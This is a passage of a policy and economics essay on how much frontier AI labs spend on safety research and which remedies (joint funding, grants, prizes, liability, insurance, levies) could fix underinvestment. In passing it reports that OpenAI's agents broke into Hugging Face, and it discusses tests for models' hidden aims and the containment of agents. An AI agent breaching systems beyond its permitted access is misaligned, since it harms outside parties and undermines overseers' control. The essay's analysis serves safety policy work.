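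Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of these papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. But DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. Outside researchers did much of the work on the rest, so counting all 107 would exaggerate what the company paid for. Researchers with no link to the main safety organisations and funders accounted for most of the growth in safety papers.

Other counts use different definitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research, lists 86 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with a Microsoft author, the same number as for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified 20% of corporate papers on generative AI (255 of 1,272) as safety and reliability research, compared with 14% of university papers. The papers date from January 2020 to March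 2025.

Companies' higher share of safety papers doesn't necessarily mean they put more of their effort into safety. Suppose a lab writes 80 capability papers and 20 safety papers. If it publishes them all, 20% of its published papers are about safety, but holding back half of the capability papers would raise that share to 33% with no more safety research. Publication rules like DeepMind's could have this effect if they hold back capability papers more often than safety papers.

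*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted technical safety papers that were on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind or had a first author from one of them. It found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024. It excluded unpublished research and findings that companies shared in other forms, so it would miss a blog post like DeepMind's on the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders.

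The papers' subjects partly fit the predictions about what labs will fund. *Real-World Gaps* found that corporate safety papers concentrated on alignment and testing, while few covered risks after release and hardly any covered AI agents. Alignment research can also improve a product, as human feedback did. But customers want safe agents too, so the shortage of papers on them is harder to explain. The companies may have neglected the subject or kept useful methods secret.

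### The figures by lab

Few of the available figures are recent, and no two labs report the same thing. The table includes papers from the three conferences, from 2019 to 2026, that have at least one author from the lab.

| Lab | Money for safety research | Share of computing power | Safety staff | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in its draft prospectus | About 6% of AI R&D use in one week of July 2026 | No known figure | 51 |
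| OpenAI | No known figure | No known current figure | No known current figure | 74 |
| Google DeepMind | No known figure | No known figure | No known figure | 107 |
| Meta | No known figure | No known figure | No known figure | No comparable count |
| xAI | No known figure | No known figure | Outside reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful team in 2026 | No comparable count |

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees across all roles in September 2026, according to thezvi. The best estimates of OpenAI's safety staff date from 2024, when a series of safety researchers left, including co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that departures had cut the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to 16. OpenAI has grown greatly since then, so his estimate is weak evidence of its safety staffing today.

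### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely rejected its requests for more computing power. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

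OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the promised amount in the fourth. Under the last schedule, a small share in the first year would not by itself have broken the promise, but OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of its capacity by July 2026.

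Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI had other safety teams, so the 1% to 2% leaves out some of its spending on safety.

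This history is good evidence that an announced share is a poor guide to actual spending. The team did not control the computing power it had been promised and had to apply for it in quarterly budgets, alongside teams building products.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on safety, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents and a survey of the companies, and goes up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach. The table gives the overall results and two of the six areas, from the institute's summary.

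| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Information sharing | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | D |
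| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | Not graded |

The Index is a poor substitute for spending figures. Ten of its indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety, the area closest to research on preventing catastrophe. A lab can therefore raise its score by publishing documents it already has, while excellent research done in secret gets little credit. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores are not a certification of how safely a model performs in use.

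Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If one of seven reviewers raised a company's score by one point, its average would rise by 0.14. That could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but not the order of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies could also object that the judges are not neutral. The institute called for a pause on training the most powerful models in 2023, and the panel includes the president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. But if the judges grade harshly in general, every company's score would be lower, which is a better reason to doubt the low grades than the ranking. The large gap between the top three companies and the rest is probably real, at least in what they disclose.

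### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests.

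Felstead cites the exercise as an example of cross-testing, which can reveal dangers that a lab's own tests miss. The exercise also avoided some of the difficulties of selling know-how. Each lab could run its tests through the service the other ordinarily offered customers, without handing over its code or seeing the inside of the other's models. Neither had to set a price, because each received test results in return.

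The exercise shows that competitors can cooperate on safety and publish results that embarrass them. But most of the tests already existed, so taking part probably cost far less than developing a new method. Two labs might cooperate to this extent even if neither would pay for a large project that both could use.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its October filing, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

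These delays may have cost more than some research programmes. Anthropic told investors that it must release new models frequently to stay competitive. Its revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a delay cost it 1% of one month's revenue, it would lose about $27 million, more than twice the budget of the AI Safety Fund.

But a pause doesn't necessarily produce knowledge that rivals can use. Engineers may spend it isolating test environments and adding monitors, which are mostly known precautions. The accounts of these delays give no figures for any staff or computing power moved to safety research, so they aren't evidence that such research has grown. Anthropic's 6% isn't evidence of growth either, because the company has published no comparable figure from before the incidents.

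### Would a third of the budget be enough?

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on AI companies to spend at least a third of their R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, but the two numbers measure different things, because the proposal concerns money, including salaries, and covers ethical use as well as safety.

Even so, a lab that gives 6% of its research computing power to safety could spend a third of its R&D budget on safety only if it spent heavily on safety staff. If computing power and staff each took half of the budget, about 61% of staff spending would have to go to safety. If computing power took more than 71% of the budget, the lab would fall short even if every researcher worked on safety. Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense, so the company's safety spending is probably well below a third of its R&D budget.

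| Level | Share devoted to safety | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Computing power for AI R&D |
| OpenAI's promise, July 2023 | 20% over four years | Computing power secured by that date |
| Bengio and co-authors, 2024 | At least a third, including ethical use | AI R&D budget |

The call for a third is a judgment about priorities, not a calculation like Jones's. A lab could reach any of these shares by relabelling product work as safety.

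Gan compares two ways to free computing power for safety research: taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. The first reduces customers' service immediately, while the second makes them wait longer for better models but gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each advance. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that a lab devoting so much to research can reduce the danger with less sacrifice by taking some computing power from capability research. That lab therefore seems to have room for more safety research without cutting off customers.

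### Why labs spend so little

Most of the shortfall in the running example comes from harm to outsiders, so low spending alone doesn't show that labs are free-riding. A free-riding lab should cut its own safety research when competitors publish more. Testing this would require several years of comparable figures from several labs.

Doubts about the danger may explain some of the differences between companies. The Index's reviewers say Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI, and Mistral ranked last. But the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose existential risks, yet it gives safety a small share of its research computing power. These leaders may fear a catastrophe but doubt that more research would prevent it. Anthropic's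 draft prospectus called the returns on its safety investments unclear.

OpenAI's Superalignment team had researchers and ideas, but according to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious work. This does not fit well with the idea that promising projects are scarce. Anthropic also says that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. This suggests that labs could do more safety research if they were willing to slow their other work, although a small field would probably struggle to spend five times as much at once.

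It is harder to tell whether labs under more competitive pressure spend less on safety. In the Index, companies trailing the leaders mostly score worse, as one would expect if they cut safety to catch up. But many of them have less money and fewer customers to protect, so they might spend less even without a race. Comparing years has a similar problem, because the number of safety papers grew as competition increased, but so did the number of researchers and the capability of the models they study.

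Changes to the labs' own promises are more direct evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute reports that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The models of the race predict such conditions, though a company could also blame its rivals to excuse a decision it would have made anyway. The conditions also concern pausing rather than research spending, and a lab that refuses to pause alone could still spend more on safety research.

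## Which remedies fit which cause

In the running example, free-riding among the labs accounts for $50 million of the spending shortfall and harm to outsiders accounts for the other $900 million, so it matters which cause a remedy addresses.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Joint funding by labs | Free-riding among the labs | Harm to outsiders |
| Public grants and prizes | Benefits that no lab can capture | Labs that ignore the findings |
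| Purchase commitments | No buyer for safety know-how | Research whose success nobody can test |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Harm that labs don't pay for | Free-riding, and disasters too large or too hard to trace |
| Levy or required safety share | Rivals that undercut the lab that spends | Labs beyond the law's reach |

### Joint funding by the labs

Under joint funding, the labs agree on a budget and split the cost. If they consider only their own benefits, this raises spending from $50 million to $100 million, a tenth of the social benchmark.

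The labs also need to know how much each one gains, and each has a reason to understate its gain. Suppose they set the budget equal to the sum of the benefits they report and split the cost in proportion to those reports. If Lab A reports 20 instead of its true 50, the budget falls to $70 million and Lab A pays $20 million instead of $50 million. It ends up about $12 million better off than if it had told the truth.

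### What US antitrust law allows

Competitors that fund research together have to make an agreement, which is subject to antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, US courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A contract to develop a test for hidden aims would probably be judged under the rule of reason. An agreement to pause development might not be, because a court could see it as a restriction on output.

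The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research contracts under antitrust law's rule of reason. Partners that notify the government can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell, so Felstead doubts that it covers a joint pause. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, likewise finds only partial protection for labs that agree to slow down until safety research catches up.

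In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These created "safety zones" for partners with no more than 20% of a market between them, and for joint research that had at least three independent substitutes. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead thinks the safety zones would probably not have helped frontier labs, so the labs mainly lost general guidance.

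Felstead proposes new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for joint AI safety research. Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about dangers from frontier models, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015, and could amend the 1993 act to allow short, reviewable pauses when specific dangers appear. In the meantime, labs can ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan. Guidance from the agencies would not stop private lawsuits. Felstead accepts that most joint safety research is probably already legal, so for research these changes would mainly remove doubt.

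In September 2026 Dario Amodei suggested that the government consider an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought none was needed, according to the Greek site Infocom. Officials were mostly sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab that had a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who held those posts under President Biden, also thought existing law was sufficient. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* similarly argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

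The two sides are partly arguing about different requests. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for safety measures. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would let companies slow development together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A lab could reasonably need new legal protection for a coordinated slowdown but not for a research fund.

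The question was still open in November. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* says the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February but had not issued the guidelines by the summer. Mondaq says the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, mentions a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt the sharing of threat information, though it is unclear how far it got. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed an exemption. In the running example, clearer law might help the labs reach $100 million, but it would give them no reason to go beyond that.

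### Public grants and the Alignment Project

A government can pay for benefits that no lab captures. But if it bought the research outright in the running example, it would have to provide the whole $1,000 million, because Lab A would stop spending its own $50 million. A matching grant would keep Lab A spending. If the government pays 95 cents of every research dollar, Lab A continues until another dollar of research is worth only five cents to it, which happens when total spending reaches $1,000 million. Lab A still pays $50 million, and the government pays $950 million.

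To set the rate, officials need to know how large the public benefit is compared with the lab's. At 90 cents instead of 95, total spending would reach only $500 million. A generous rate also tempts a lab to relabel product work as safety research, since the government would pay for nearly all of it.

The Alignment Project avoids that temptation by paying outside researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the project and offers grants of up to £1 million, along with computing power from Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 the British government said the project's funding had grown to £27 million, partly through contributions from labs, and announced a first round of 60 projects in eight countries.

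This design suits research that any lab could use but none would pay for. The computing power also helps universities, which often have ideas they can't afford to test. But £27 million is less than a seventh of even the low estimate of what Anthropic spent on computing for safety work in the first half of 2026. Outside researchers may also lack access to labs' unreleased models, and no lab has to use what they find.

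Like a private donor, a public funder needs to know which projects labs would soon do anyway. Since the Hugging Face breach, labs have had stronger commercial reasons to keep agents inside their test environments. A grant for a speculative way of building safer models is therefore more likely to fund research that wouldn't otherwise happen than a grant for containing agents.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

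A funder that can't judge research proposals can promise to pay for results instead. In the earlier example, each research team costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of finding the method for detecting hidden aims. Ten teams would be best for society, but Lab A funds only two. Suppose the government offers a prize of $105 million, which all successful teams share equally. With ten teams competing, each expects to win about $10.2 million, slightly more than it costs to enter. With eleven, each would expect only about $9.4 million, so an eleventh team would stay out.

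With a prize, the government doesn't need to know which approach is best, and it pays nothing if every team fails. But it needs a reliable test of success. If it rewards finding hidden aims that testers have planted, teams may produce a method that finds only planted ones. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to spend $10 million up front, so they suit companies better than universities.

A purchase commitment pays for using a safety method as well as discovering it. Suppose the government promises to buy audits of four frontier models, at $30 million each, from the first company whose method passes an independent trial. If each audit costs $18 million to run, the company has $48 million left to cover its research, enough for the $40 million project in the running example. The company can sell audits without revealing its method, and Labs C and D get audits they would not have paid for.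 The plan fails if a lab refuses to let the auditor in, or if no company believes the government will still have the money when the method is ready.

In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in advance to buying pneumococcal vaccines. Manufacturers had already developed much of the science, so the program's success is better evidence that advance commitments increase supply than that they lead to discoveries. Officials could also test the vaccines in trials, but nobody yet has an equally trusted test for hidden aims in an AI model.

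### Liability

Liability makes a lab count harm it would otherwise ignore. The next table applies this to the running example, again assuming that 40% of the benefit to outsiders comes from checks on Lab A's own models. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Share of outside harm that labs must pay for | Total if labs choose separately | Total if labs fund research jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 |
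| 10% | 86 | 190 |
| 50% | 230 | 550 |
| All | 410 | 1,000 |

Even perfect liability raises spending only to $410 million, because Lab A still ignores the harm its research prevents at other labs. Joint funding adds little on its own, but once labs have to pay for all the harm they cause, it adds $590 million and brings spending up to the social benchmark.

Liability, the remedy in the last row, requires courts to know which lab caused the harm and how much harm it did, and no lab can pay for the largest disasters. It therefore cannot work for the research that matters most.

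### Trout's case for an insurance mutual

Compulsory insurance turns a possible future payment into a yearly premium. If an insurer can see how careful a lab is, it can charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it. Trout argues that insurers can also fund research that their customers neglect. US car insurers, for example, jointly pay for an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

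He warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If many companies had to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of accidents, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest labs would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have no more reason to be careful than the labs themselves.

Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophic risks, with limits of at least $2 billion, and wouldn't let them buy the insurance from their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurance companies provide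 the cover together if the labs don't.

Trout's model is the US nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and later a mutual insurer that covers only its members and whose premiums are affected by the inspections. Critics point out that a conventional insurer already covered the industry before the accident. Trout accepts this, but takes it as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside investors.

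A mutual insurer owned by AI labs would gain from any research that reduced claims against its members. Suppose it covers four labs for $2 billion each, and a research project lowers each lab's yearly chance of a full claim by half a percentage point. Expected claims fall by $40 million a year, enough to pay for a large project. But if the project lowers the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, they fall by $800,000 a year, even if the disaster would do trillions of dollars of damage. A mutual is mainly a way to make labs fund research jointly, and does little about harm far above the policy limit. A lab that could already afford to pay $2 billion bears no more of the harm than before.

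Trout acknowledges other limits. A mutual would not fund entirely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' products. Insurers would struggle to price risks with so little history, though they could still demand specific precautions. Under a negligence rule, a dominant insurer might avoid research that raised the standard of care, because its customers would then be liable more often. He therefore prefers strict liability. Trout works for an AI insurer, which he says did not fund the article.

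### A levy or a required share

In a race, a lab that spends on safety research can lose profit to its rivals. If every lab has to spend at the same time, none can get ahead by skipping the research while the others do it.

A levy collects money from each lab, for instance in proportion to revenue, and pays for research that all of them can use. Officials need to know only the labs' revenue to collect it, but they still have to decide how much to raise. In the running example, a levy of $1 billion would benefit outsiders by about $2.7 billion but leave the four labs about $650 million worse off than they are now, so the labs would have good reason to lobby against it.

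A required safety share lets each lab choose its own research, drawing on what its staff know. But officials need a definition of safety research that auditors can enforce, and labs may duplicate one another's work or keep the results secret. The requirement also may not slow the race, since it led labs in Gan's model to speed up their capability research. Both remedies also give an advantage to foreign labs that don't have to comply.

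### When subsidies and cheaper computing reduce safety

A government might hope that labs with cheaper computing power would do more safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Performance helps a lab win the race but can also make its system harder to keep safe. A lab's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

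S^α / P^(θβ)

where S is the computing power it uses for safety and P is the amount it uses for performance. The exponent α measures how much safety work helps, β how quickly computing power improves performance, and θ how much each improvement in performance makes safety harder.

Suppose a subsidy leads a lab to buy four times as much computing power for both safety and performance, with α and β both equal to 0.5. The lab starts with 9-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster, or a 10% chance of causing one. If θ is 0.5, the extra safety work reduces the risk more than the extra performance adds to it, and the chance of disaster falls to about 7%. If θ is 1.5, the chance rises to about 14%. For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

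A large enough subsidy to a single lab puts it so far ahead that it no longer needs to race, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. But a smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous, and so can helping a lab that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals. A government that wanted to back the most careful lab would have to know how careful each one really was, and be willing to make one company dominant.

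These results come from numerical solutions of a simple model, and nobody has measured θ for real systems. They also assume that a lab can use the computing power for anything. Computing power reserved for safety is a better subsidy, but if it goes to work the lab would have done anyway, the lab can move its own chips to capability research. Giving it to universities carries less of this risk, because they aren't in the race.

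### Would labs respond by taking more risk?

Better safety research may lead a lab to release more powerful models sooner. If a new method halves the risk of each release and the lab then releases twice as many equally ambitious models, the total risk stays about the same.

How much a lab changes its plans when its releases become safer depends on what was holding it back. A lab that ignores most of the harm it could cause has little reason to change them when that harm becomes less likely. Suppose each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, of which the lab would pay $10 billion. A method that halves the chance saves the lab an average of $5 million per release and saves outsiders $45 million. If a typical release earns $100 million, the $5 million will hardly change the lab's plans, so outsiders keep most of the benefit.

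The objection is much stronger if a lab aims for a fixed level of risk. Under their safety frameworks, some labs hold back a model until its safeguards are good enough. A better safeguard then lets the lab release a more capable model, which gives customers a better product but leaves the public at the same risk as before.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of new car-safety rules by driving more dangerously. A 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving. But a lab may gain much more than a driver does by arriving first. In Gan's model, racing labs sped up when safety research became more productive, but this cancelled only about a quarter of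 the reduction in risk.

Another version of the objection is that research that prevents small, visible failures but not large ones could remove useful warnings and leave the main danger in place. Small accidents can make labs and governments more careful. The Hugging Face breach, for example, led OpenAI to pause some of its training. This objection is a reason to prefer methods that reveal a model's hidden aims over methods that only make it behave well in ordinary use. But it is a poor reason to let accidents happen, because they hurt people and nobody can ensure that the next one will be small.

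A funder can reduce the problem by choosing research that would also justify holding a model back. For example, a reliable test for hidden aims can show that a model is too dangerous to release, which helps if the lab has committed in advance to act on a bad result. A limit on how fast all labs advance would also keep them from using better safety methods to move faster, but labs would probably need a law or an antitrust exemption to adopt one.
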